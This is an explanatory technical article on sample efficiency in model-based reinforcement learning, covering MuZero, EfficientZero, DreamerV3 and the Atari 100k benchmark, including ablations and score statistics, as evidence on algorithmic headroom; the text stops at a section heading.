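# Sample-efficient model-based reinforcement learning as evidence of algorithmic headroom

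## What sample efficiency measures and why it bears on algorithmic headroom

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such programs have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, usually after far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that AlphaZero, a board-game program, played 21 million games during training, which would take a professional playing five games a day 11,500 years.

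Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how well a program performs after a fixed amount of real experience, or how little experience it needs to reach a fixed performance. Since about 2019, several groups have improved it with programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero passed the average human score on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play per game. DreamerV3, released in 2023, found diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

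Some writers take these results as a sign of large algorithmic headroom, meaning the improvement still available from better algorithms with data and hardware held fixed. Others think the gains are narrow, require extra computation, or reflect the choice of test.

### Agents, values and world models

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent sees the picture on the screen, chooses a joystick move, and receives a new picture and a reward, the number of points it just scored. One action, with the observation and reward that follow, is one *environment step*. Atari agents usually hold each action for four video frames, so a step covers four frames.

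The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions, in practice a neural network that puts a probability on each available move. Training aims at a policy that earns the most reward over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, writes the quantity to maximise, the return, as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 15 steps from now is worth 0.86 of a point today. The *value* of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Values matter because rewards come late. Saving the ball in Breakout earns nothing until the ball reaches a brick, but a good value estimate rises as soon as the paddle is in place.

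A *model-free* agent learns its policy or its values directly from experience. It tries moves, tracks which ones preceded points, and makes those moves more likely, without ever predicting the next screen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this method's heavy need for data to sampling, because every improvement of the policy requires trials and a large environment requires a great many of them.

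Replay is the simplest way to learn from fewer real steps. The agent stores its steps in a buffer and learns from them again later. The *replay ratio* is how much learning it does per real step. Raising the ratio lets the agent learn more from the same experience but takes more computation. This works only up to a point, because old steps come from an earlier, worse policy.

A *model-based* agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts what will follow an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use the term narrowly, to mean a learned function from a state and an action to the next state, together with a predictor of reward, while much of the wider AI literature uses it to mean a general-purpose simulator. The narrow sense is enough for the Atari agents, some of which predict whole images while others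 predict only a compressed internal state.

An agent can use such a model to try out action sequences before choosing a move. EfficientZero does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the promising sequences further. DreamerV3 instead uses *imagination*, in which the agent trains its policy on sequences that the model generates, as if they were real play.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, an early agent that learns from imagined play. The agent first plays the real game at random and records the frames. It then trains a video model that takes four frames and an action and predicts the next frame and the reward. Next it trains its policy inside the video model, typically in bursts of 50 steps that start from a real recorded frame. The bursts are short because the model's errors compound, so a long imagined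 game drifts away from the real one. The agent then collects new frames from the real game with the improved policy and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, SimPLe has taken about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one, or roughly 150 imagined steps for each real step.

The pattern goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1991, and is still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) places five recent agents, including DreamerV3, in the same family.

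### The Atari 100k test

Kaiser and colleagues also set the budget that most later work on data-efficient game playing adopted. Atari 100k allows 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. At four frames a step, that is 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The original deep Q-network (DQN), the model-free agent that made Atari a standard test in 2015, trained on 500 times as much, 200 million frames or about 925 hours of play per game. Researchers normally train a separate agent for each game, starting from random weights.

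The 26 games are a subset of the 57 on which researchers usually report full Atari results. The blogger 1a3orn points out in *EfficientZero: How It Works* (2021) that an agent can make progress fairly easily in these games. They do not include Montezuma's Revenge, where even the first reward is hard to find.

Raw scores do not compare across games, since a good result is about 30 in Breakout and several thousand in Alien. Researchers therefore convert them to a *human-normalized score*:

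(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the recorded human player gets 1. The human figures come from players who had practised for about two hours. In Breakout, Ye and colleagues list 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the human and 414.1 for EfficientZero:

(414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 412.4 / 28.8 ≈ 14.3

In Alien the three figures are 227.8, 7,127.7 and 808.5:

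(808.5 − 227.8) / (7,127.7 − 227.8) = 580.7 / 6,899.9 ≈ 0.08

The same algorithm, with the same budget, beat random play by fourteen times as much as the human did in one game and by about a twelfth as much in the other.

Over all 26 games, EfficientZero's mean human-normalized score is 1.943 and its median is 1.090. The mean is much higher because Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing supply about half of the total. The median is the average of the two middle scores, 1.16 for Pong and 1.02 for Qbert. EfficientZero outscored the human reference in 14 of the 26 games, so an agent can be called "human-level on Atari 100k" and still lose badly in several of them.

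Chance also affects these scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of several agents 100 times on the benchmark. For SPR, the strongest agent before EfficientZero, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of the 0.08 by which SPR improved on a rival. They estimated that a dependable median takes 50 to 100 runs, which few groups have the compute for, and Ye and colleagues reported three for EfficientZero.

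### Samples and computation

Atari 100k gives each agent the same amount of experience and compares their scores. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) instead fixes a score and defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an agent needs to reach that score. Dorner prefers this measure because it is easier to interpret. An agent that needs half the samples is twice as efficient, but twice the score in Breakout does not clearly mean playing twice as well. EfficientZero's human-normalized mean of 1.94 compares its scores with those of people after similar practice, so it does not mean that EfficientZero learns about twice as fast as a person.

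Neither version counts *compute efficiency*, which is how little computation an agent needs to reach a fixed performance, whatever the amount of experience. The two can point in opposite directions. Take two invented agents that both end up at a human-normalized score of 1:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Play at normal speed | 1.85 hours | 185 hours |
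| Computation on one graphics processor | 50 hours | 5 hours |

Agent A is a hundred times more sample-efficient than Agent B but ten times less compute-efficient. Which one is better depends on how long each environment step takes. If the environment is a physical robot limited to real time, Agent A finishes training in about 52 hours and Agent B in about 190. If it is a game emulator that runs a thousand times faster than the original console, Agent B collects all its experience in 11 minutes and finishes training in a little over five hours, while Agent A still needs 50.

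Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, tuned Rainbow, a model-free descendant of DQN, to make more learning updates per environment step. At 100,000 steps there was no clear winner between the tuned Rainbow and the model-based SimPLe, and Kaiser and colleagues later counted 13 wins for each. Rainbow finished training within 24 hours, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

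### The headroom argument

One argument for algorithmic headroom starts from the gap in sample efficiency between people and machines. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words' worth of language before adulthood, while a frontier language model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The argument is that if brains can learn from so little data, some algorithm can too.

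Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by making three changes to an existing agent, MuZero. Each change was useful, and none was a large departure in design. 1a3orn reasons that if one paper can contain three such improvements, they are probably not rare, and calls the result moderate to strong evidence that "we're nowhere near the top of possible RL performance", even without major conceptual breakthroughs.

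Spelled out, the argument from agents like EfficientZero needs four premises:

1. Agents have matched human data efficiency on some tasks.
2. Better algorithms did it, and more hardware or a convenient benchmark did not.
3. The gain also saves computation, or would at scale.
4. The gain carries over to general tasks.

The conclusion is that large algorithmic gains remain.

That conclusion is inductive, because gains already made are no longer headroom and the argument has to assume that past ease of improvement predicts future ease. 1a3orn notes that EfficientZero is roughly 500 times more sample-efficient than the first DQN, and that another factor of 500 would mean learning an Atari game from scratch in under thirty seconds, which is probably impossible for any learner because discovering the rules takes longer than that. Any large remaining gains must therefore be in harder tasks or in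 computation, so good Atari scores alone are not enough to support the argument.

To judge whether agents have matched human data efficiency, we need to compare agent and human scores on each game after equal practice time, and also look at studies of human players. The comparison depends on how the testers obtained the human scores and how much of the human performance comes from a *prior*, which is whatever a learner already knows or assumes before it starts. For example, a person who has never played Breakout still knows that balls bounce.

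To test whether an agent's score comes from its algorithm, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one component, retrain the agent, and measure how far the score falls. They also compare agents with stronger baselines, such as Kielak's Rainbow. If a model-based agent only ties with a well-tuned model-free one, its model contributes less than its developers thought. Researchers can also use more runs and games outside the usual 26 to see how much the choice of benchmark contributes.

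The premise about computation follows from the definition of headroom, which holds both hardware and data fixed. An agent that uses a hundredth of the experience but ten times the processor time is an improvement only where experience is the scarcer input. Relevant evidence includes measurements of training time and processor use at equal scores, and experiments that vary the size of the network. Opinion also divides most sharply on this premise. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that algorithmic headroom exists but argues that most of it consists of gaining sample efficiency by using more computation per real example. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that one consumer gaming processor would be enough even to train human-level machines. He says he bases this mainly on an estimate of how much computing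 the brain does, and less on sample efficiency.

Evidence of generality has to come from outside the 26 games. Researchers can run the same agent with the same settings in very different environments, as Hafner and colleagues did with DreamerV3, or alter a game after training and check whether the agent can still play it. A harder test is *transfer*, in which an agent learns a new task better or faster because of what it learned on earlier ones. Atari 100k cannot measure transfer because agents start each game from scratch.

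## Agents that plan with a learned model, from MuZero to EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 as a successor to its board-game program AlphaZero. AlphaZero chooses moves by looking ahead with a simulator of the game. MuZero learns a substitute for the simulator from its own play, so it can also play Atari games without being given the rules.

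### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, split the agent into three neural networks:

- The representation network *h* turns the recent screens into an internal state, a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network *g* takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
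- The prediction network *f* takes an internal state and outputs a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and policies rather than the next screen, so its internal states can leave out scenery that has no effect on play.

To choose a move in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search entirely within its internal states. Each simulation has three stages.

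1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the search walks down the tree of states it has already explored. At each one it takes the action with the highest value of

   Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

   where Q is the average return found so far after that action, P is the probability that the prediction network gives it, N(s,a) is how often the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries from that state, and c is about 1.25 in a search this small.
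2. Expansion. When the search reaches an action it has not tried, the dynamics network computes the reward and the new state, and the prediction network supplies a policy and a value for that state.
3. Backup. The search adds the new value, together with the rewards met on the way, to the averages of every action on the path.

Suppose that after ten simulations the search has tried "left" eight times, with an average of 0.60, and "right" twice, with an average of 0.50. The network gave them probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The formula gives 0.89 for left and 0.96 for right. The next simulation goes right, because two tries are too few to rule it out.

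After the last simulation, MuZero converts the visit counts into a policy π and samples an action from it to play. It also keeps ν, the average value at the starting state. The search policy π is usually better than the network's own policy p, because the search evaluates the actions p suggests by predicting their consequences.

Training uses that gap. MuZero takes a stretch of stored play, runs its model forward five steps with the actions it really took, and adjusts all three networks together to reduce

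loss = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three ℓ terms measure the error in the predicted reward, value and policy at each step, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The reward target u is the reward that actually followed. The policy target is the search policy π, so the network learns to imitate its own search, and the next search then starts from a better network. The value target z adds up the next n real rewards and finishes with a search estimate:

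zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Ending on an estimate, called bootstrapping, lets the agent learn whether a position was good without waiting until the end of a long game. MuZero set n to 10 in Atari.

MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 20.4 on 57 Atari games, compared with 19.2 for R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the amount of search in the trained agent. In Go, it kept getting stronger with searches of up to 10 seconds a move, a hundred times the search used in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, and the agent played well even when it followed its policy network without searching. So search in Atari matters mostly for training. When they replaced the search-based objective with a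 model-free one in Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Atari seems harder to model than Go. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with an added decoder that turned the internal states back into pictures. The states were more accurate in the board games. In both kinds of game, the model became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, and planning made up for some of the errors.

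### Relearning from old experience

Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, a variant for smaller data budgets. It searches stored positions again with the latest networks, which produces new policy and value targets for the same screens, actions and rewards, whereas ordinary replay trains repeatedly on the same target. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 7.31, compared with 2.31 for Rainbow and 4.31 for LASER, both model-free.

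Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, then tested how far this could go. They changed the share of training targets that came from old positions and kept the total computation constant:

| Frames per game | Median, 57 games | Mean, 57 games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13.3 | 40.9 |
| 200 million | 10.1 | 28.6 |
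| 20 million | 1.27 | 4.51 |

The first tenfold cut in data lowered the median score by about a quarter, and the next lowered the remaining score by almost nine tenths. Trained only on recordings of a DQN agent, without playing any games itself, MuZero equalled or beat that agent in 44 of 46 games.

Atari 100k allows 400,000 frames, a fiftieth of the smallest budget in the table. Ye and colleagues' own implementation of MuZero, with Reanalyze, got a mean of 0.562 and a median of 0.227 on it, worse than the model-free SPR's 0.704 and 0.415. It outscored the human reference in only five of the 26 games. Reanalyze refreshes old targets using the learned model, so it is not enough when that model is poor. Ye and colleagues traced the weakness to three problems: the model gets too little to learn from, its reward predictions go wrong over several steps, and its value targets contain rewards earned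 by outdated policies. Each of EfficientZero's changes addresses one of these.

### EfficientZero's three changes

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies. In many games almost every reward is zero, and the value targets are noisy because they depend on the network's own estimates. Yet each step of play also supplies a much richer signal, the next screen. EfficientZero's *self-supervised consistency loss* uses it. The dynamics network predicts the next internal state, ŝₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ). Once the next screen arrives, the representation network computes the state that the prediction should have matched, sₜ₊₁ = h(oₜ₊₁). The loss rewards agreement between them:

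L = −cos( sg(P₁(sₜ₊₁)), P₂(P₁(ŝₜ₊₁)) )

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks. The sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training adjusts the prediction towards the observed state without changing the observed state. Otherwise the networks could reach perfect agreement by mapping every screen to the same numbers. An EfficientZero state contains 2,304 numbers, so one step gives the model far more feedback than a single reward does. The method comes from SimSiam, a technique for learning from unlabelled images. SPR already had a similar loss, but used it only to improve how a model-free agent represents the screen, whereas EfficientZero also searches with the resulting model.

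The *value prefix* deals with timing. If a player in Pong stands still while the ball flies past, anyone can predict the loss of a point, but hardly anyone can name the exact frame. MuZero has to name the step. Suppose the true rewards over five steps are 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 and the model is one step late, predicting 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. It is wrong at two steps, although the total is right. The search only ever uses the rewards as a sum:

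Q(sₜ, a) = (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁) + γᵏvₜ₊ₖ

EfficientZero therefore predicts the whole bracket, called the value prefix, from the sequence of predicted states. It does this with a recurrent network, which reads its inputs in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps. Predicting each reward separately gave lower error on the training data but much higher error on new data when the model looked five steps ahead, so this method was memorising the timing of rewards.

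The *off-policy correction* changes the value target z. Rewards in replayed steps reflect the mistakes of the older, worse policy that earned them. EfficientZero takes fewer real rewards from older play and then runs a fresh search with the current networks:

zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ₋₁ + γˡ · νₜ₊ₗ(new search)

The number of real rewards, l, is 5 for new data and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps of age, to a minimum of 1. In the game Up N Down, Ye and colleagues compared the targets with values they measured by continuing play with the final model. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for the oldest data and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the newest.

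### What each change contributed

Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and retrained the agent on all 26 games:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero (none of the three) | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The consistency loss matters most. Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and tried to reconstruct screens from the predicted states. The reconstructions were recognisable only when the agent had trained with the loss.

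Removing each of the three improvements separately lowers the mean by a total of 1.99, but EfficientZero's mean is only 1.38 above MuZero's. With the value prefix and the correction but no consistency loss, the mean is 0.32 above MuZero's. We would expect this if the correction depends on searches in the learned model, since a poor model gives poor searches. The results also bear on 1a3orn's argument that a paper with three such improvements suggests many more remain to be found. They fit one large improvement, close to an existing idea, and two smaller ones that help mainly when the large one is present.

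Results for individual games are less consistent than the averages. Ye and colleagues explain that the value prefix helps most where rewards are rare, as in Pong, and less where they are frequent, as in Qbert. But in their own scores, removing the prefix hurts Qbert more, cutting its score from 13,782 to 6,360, while Pong falls from 20.1 to 16.8. In Crazy Climber the agent does better without it. A follow-up on eight games, with slightly shorter training, gives very different scores for some of the same versions. Breakout without the consistency loss scores 237 in the main ablation and 12 in the follow-up, and Qbert without the correction scores 13,638 in one and 3,948 in the other. The ranking of the changes by average effect is probably right, but the size of an effect in any single game is not reliable.

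### EfficientZero's scores and the trouble with averages

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 400,000 | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| SPR | 400,000 | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| DQN | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.959 |

EfficientZero's mean and median scores were both more than two and a half times as high as SPR's, and roughly level with those of DQN, which trained for far longer. Other papers quote two sets of figures for EfficientZero. The first version of its paper gave a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%. The current abstract gives 194.3% and 109.0%, but the results section still has the old pair, which *MuDreamer* (2024), a paper on a later world-model agent, also cites.

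Breakout alone accounts for 28% of EfficientZero's mean normalized score, and the other 25 games average 1.45. EfficientZero trailed the human in 12 games, scoring less than half the human score in 11 of them and less than a tenth in six. In Private Eye, a detective game with long gaps between rewards, it scored 97 points against the human's 69,571, a normalized score of 0.001.

The median hides the defeats completely. If EfficientZero had scored zero in all 12 of its losing games, its median would still be 1.090. Agarwal and colleagues make this objection in general terms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, along with the opposite one about the mean, which one or two enormous scores can dominate. They propose several replacements:

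- The *interquartile mean* pools every run of every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.
- The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a score of 1, so a huge win in one game cannot cancel a loss in another.
- *Confidence intervals*, which they compute by repeatedly resampling the runs, show how far the result could move by chance.
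- *Performance profiles* plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

Ye and colleagues list each of their 78 runs, three per game. The interquartile mean over those runs is about 1.02 and the optimality gap about 0.37. The lead over SPR is reliable even though intervals from only three runs tend to be too narrow, because EfficientZero was clearly ahead on all four summary measures when Ye and colleagues applied Agarwal's software. It is less certain that EfficientZero outperformed the human reference. A typical run roughly matched it, although the mean of 1.94 suggests a score well above it.

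Agarwal and colleagues found that differences in testing procedure can affect scores more than differences between agents. Researchers usually test an agent at the end of training. The reported score for CURL, a model-free agent, was instead its best result from several tests during training, which made it appear to beat an older agent, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues tested DER the same way, it scored far above CURL.

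Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) note in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper that introduced DreamerV3, that EfficientZero resets game levels early, "making a comparison difficult". Restarting a game before it ends lets an agent see more varied situations within the same fixed budget than if it played every game to the end. None of Ye and colleagues' ablations turns off the early resets, so their results do not show how much the resets affect the score.

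### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero could only choose from a short list of actions. For three simulated robot tasks, Ye and colleagues had to divide the movement of each joint into five settings. This is impractical for larger robots, because six joints would give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations to search. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the agent to handle continuous movements and changed two of its main parts.

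Wang and colleagues replaced the tree search with *Gumbel search*, which Danihelka and colleagues had developed for MuZero in 2021. At the root of the tree, it adds random Gumbel noise to the network's preferences and keeps the K actions with the highest totals, which gives K different actions while still favouring the likely ones. The search then tries all K briefly, drops the worse half, runs more simulations on the rest, and repeats until one is left. For continuous movements, where the possible actions can't be listed, Wang and colleagues draw some candidates from the current policy and some from a flattened version of it, so that the search also considers movements to which the policy assigns low probability.

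Their argument for the method is a guarantee of *policy improvement*:

q(s, a*) ≥ average of q(s, a) over the current policy

Here q is the value of an action and a* is the action the search picks. The proof is that the best of a set of candidates is at least as good as their average, and the average over many candidates from the policy approaches the policy's own average. This requires accurate values and an unlimited number of candidates, while the agent uses 8 candidates in Atari and 16 in robot control. In practice, the method lets the agent search with 16 simulations per Atari move, where EfficientZero used 50.

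Their other main change takes the off-policy correction further. EfficientZero's targets always kept at least one reward from the old play. EfficientZero V2 can drop them all and use the *search-based value estimate*, which averages the value of the starting state over the N simulations of a fresh search:

V(s₀) = (1/N) Σₙ [ r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴV(ŝ_H) ]

The rewards r̂ and states ŝ all come from the model, and H is the depth that simulation n reached. Since Reanalyze runs these searches anyway, the estimate needs no extra computation. Wang and colleagues prove that its error shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect, but a bad model gives bad targets. They therefore use ordinary multi-step targets during the first 40,000 training steps and for the most recent 20,000 stored steps, where the real rewards are still a good guide. In an ablation covering only three Atari games, replacing this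 mixture with multi-step targets alone cut the score from 61,810 to 26,023 in Asterix and from 16,058 to 9,463 in Qbert.

Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 reaches a mean human-normalized score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 on Atari 100k. Their table lists 2.247 and 0.917 for BBF, a model-free agent, and 1.120 and 0.490 for DreamerV3. However, the summary figures for EfficientZero V2 don't match its 26 game scores in the same table, which give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23 under the usual formula. EfficientZero V2 is ahead of the other agents in the table with either pair of figures, but the second decimal place is unreliable.

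EfficientZero V2 beat the human in 15 games, one more than EfficientZero, with Bank Heist the addition. Two thirds of the improvement in scores comes from Asterix, Demon Attack and Krull, where EfficientZero had already beaten the human by a wide margin. The Private Eye score stayed at 100. The score in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, fell from 21.8 to 0. MuZero, EfficientZero and every ablated version had scored exactly 21.8 there, which suggests they all learned the same fixed behavior, such as always walking forward. EfficientZero V2 apparently never found it.

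EfficientZero V2's results on a wider range of tasks are better evidence of progress. On 20 simulated robot tasks that give the agent joint positions and speeds, with 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience, it averaged 723 points out of 1,000. TD-MPC2, which is designed for such tasks, averaged 741, and DreamerV3 averaged 517. On 20 tasks that give only camera images, with 100,000 or 200,000 steps, EfficientZero V2 averaged 726 and DreamerV3 averaged 499. Across all 66 tasks, including Atari, EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 in 50, although its lead narrowed when every agent had more data. Wang and colleagues ran each robot task three times.

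### Atari 100k in 2025 and 2026

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the holder of the Atari 100k record, but left it out of its own comparison, which it limited to agents without look-ahead search for fairness. *MuDreamer* had set the same limit a year earlier. Many newer world-model agents act directly from a trained policy without searching during play, so they effectively compete in a separate class.

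*DyMoDreamer* (2025), from September of that year, has a table of that class:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| STORM | 1.267 | 0.584 |
| OC-STORM | 1.348 | 0.438 |
| HarmonyDream | 1.365 | 0.671 |
| DIAMOND | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| DyMoDreamer | 1.566 | 0.713 |

DyMoDreamer leads this group, but its mean and median are both below those of the 2021 EfficientZero. DIAMOND has the second-highest mean and the lowest median, so even the order within the table depends on the choice of average.

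The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty about each score. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean score of 1.142 for STORM, rerun with its official code and settings, while *DyMoDreamer* lists 1.267. That difference of 0.125 is larger than the gap between STORM and OC-STORM. The new agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* reached a mean of 1.104 with one model for all the games, which is harder than training a separate agent for each.

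The newer papers share most of a procedure. *JEDI* (2026) describes the usual one for world-model agents, with colour screens shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, four frames per step, and the same normalization formula. EfficientZero used 96 × 96 screens. *DyMoDreamer* tests the final version of each agent over 100 games, while *MuDreamer* averaged 10 games for each of five runs. Freeway often gets special treatment because the agent scores only when it crosses the whole road, which random moves almost never achieve within the budget. *DyMoDreamer* therefore uses a fixed rate of random actions there, a method adapted from an earlier agent, IRIS. It scored 6.4, while DreamerV3 and both STORM agents scored 0. DIAMOND scored 33, above the human score of 30.

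Agarwal and colleagues' advice has had some effect. *From Observations to Events* (2026) plots the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap together, with confidence intervals and performance profiles. *NASDAQ* (2026), on a value-learning agent, gives intervals for every game over five runs, and some are very wide, such as 34 to 432 for SPR's average of 180 in Bank Heist. In Breakout, NASDAQ scores 17 and DreamerV3 scores 10, while EfficientZero scored 414.

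## Agents that learn in imagination, from DreamerV3 to Dreamer 4

DreamerV3's mean human-normalized score on Atari 100k is 1.25, well below EfficientZero's 1.94. But DreamerV3's developers wanted an algorithm that works on very different problems without retuning, and it learns Atari games, simulated robot control, 3D mazes and Minecraft with the same settings. Its results are therefore better evidence of whether gains in sample efficiency extend beyond a few simple games.

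DreamerV3 is the third agent in a series. The first could handle only continuous movements, as in robot control, and the second passed human scores on Atari using far more than 100,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues released the DreamerV3 paper in January 2023, revised it in April 2024 and published it in Nature in April 2025. They altered the algorithm and the tests between versions, and some headline numbers changed a lot.

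### The world model

DreamerV3 trains three neural networks side by side: the world model, a *critic* that estimates values, and an *actor*, which is the policy (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the Nature version).

The world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. Its state at step t has two parts: a memory of the past, hₜ, and a compressed description of the current observation, zₜ. Several smaller networks work on them:

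- The sequence model updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder compresses the new observation xₜ: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
- The dynamics predictor guesses the same description without the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- Three more networks take hₜ and zₜ and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself.

The sign ~ means the network samples its output from a probability distribution. During real play, the model takes z from the encoder. In imagination there is no screen to encode, so the model takes ẑ from the dynamics predictor and combines it with the next action to compute the next state.

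The world model trains on stretches of 64 stored steps and reduces the sum of three losses:

L = L(prediction) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 · L(representation)

The prediction loss measures the errors in the reward, the continuation signal and the rebuilt observation. The other two compare the encoder's distribution q with the dynamics predictor's distribution p:

L(dynamics) = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L(representation) = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

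KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The stop-gradient sg works as it does in EfficientZero. The dynamics loss therefore moves the guess towards the encoder's description, and the representation loss moves the description towards something easier to guess. The representation loss has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, so training mostly adjusts the guess.

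The encoder could make its descriptions perfectly predictable by leaving everything out. The max(1, …) in both formulas guards against this. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, the two losses no longer affect training, which then focuses on the prediction loss. This technique is called *free bits*. Earlier versions of Dreamer also needed a different weight on the representation loss for each kind of scene. Detailed 3D scenes contain much that is irrelevant to the task, so they need strong pressure towards simple descriptions. In a plain 2D game, the ball may be only a few pixels, and the same pressure would erase it. Free bits combined with a small representation loss work for both.

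### Training the actor and critic

The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of 16 states. Each sequence starts from a state in the replay buffer. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and the reward, and the process repeats. The model does not need to generate images to do this.

Sixteen steps are too few to reach most rewards, so the training target combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates. DreamerV3 computes it backwards from the last state, where it equals the critic's value:

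Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. Suppose the agent imagines three states. The first action earns 1 point and the second earns nothing, and the critic values the second and third states at 0.5 and 0.8. Then R₃ is 0.8, R₂ is 0.997 × 0.8 ≈ 0.80, and

R₁ = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 1.78

If the critic had valued the first state at 1.2, the sequence went 0.58 better than expected. The critic moves its estimate towards 1.78, and the actor makes the first action more likely in proportion to the difference. When a sequence goes worse than expected, the actor makes the first action less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying new actions.

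MuZero searches before every move and trains its policy network to copy the result, whereas DreamerV3 samples each move from its actor without looking ahead. Its world model affects the move only through what the actor learned in training. Choosing a move therefore takes little compute, and the method suits continuous movements, where a search has no finite list of actions to try. Searching during play can correct a poor policy, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this mattered little in Atari. MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and policies, while DreamerV3's learns mostly from reconstructing its observations.

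Zidan and colleagues sort such agents by how they use the model: to add imagined steps to the replay buffer, to train a policy by passing gradients back through imagined sequences, or to search ahead. DreamerV3 fits the second group only loosely. The 2023 version passed gradients back through the model for continuous actions, but the Nature version treats every action as in the example above and learns only from how well the sequence turned out.

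### One configuration for over 150 tasks

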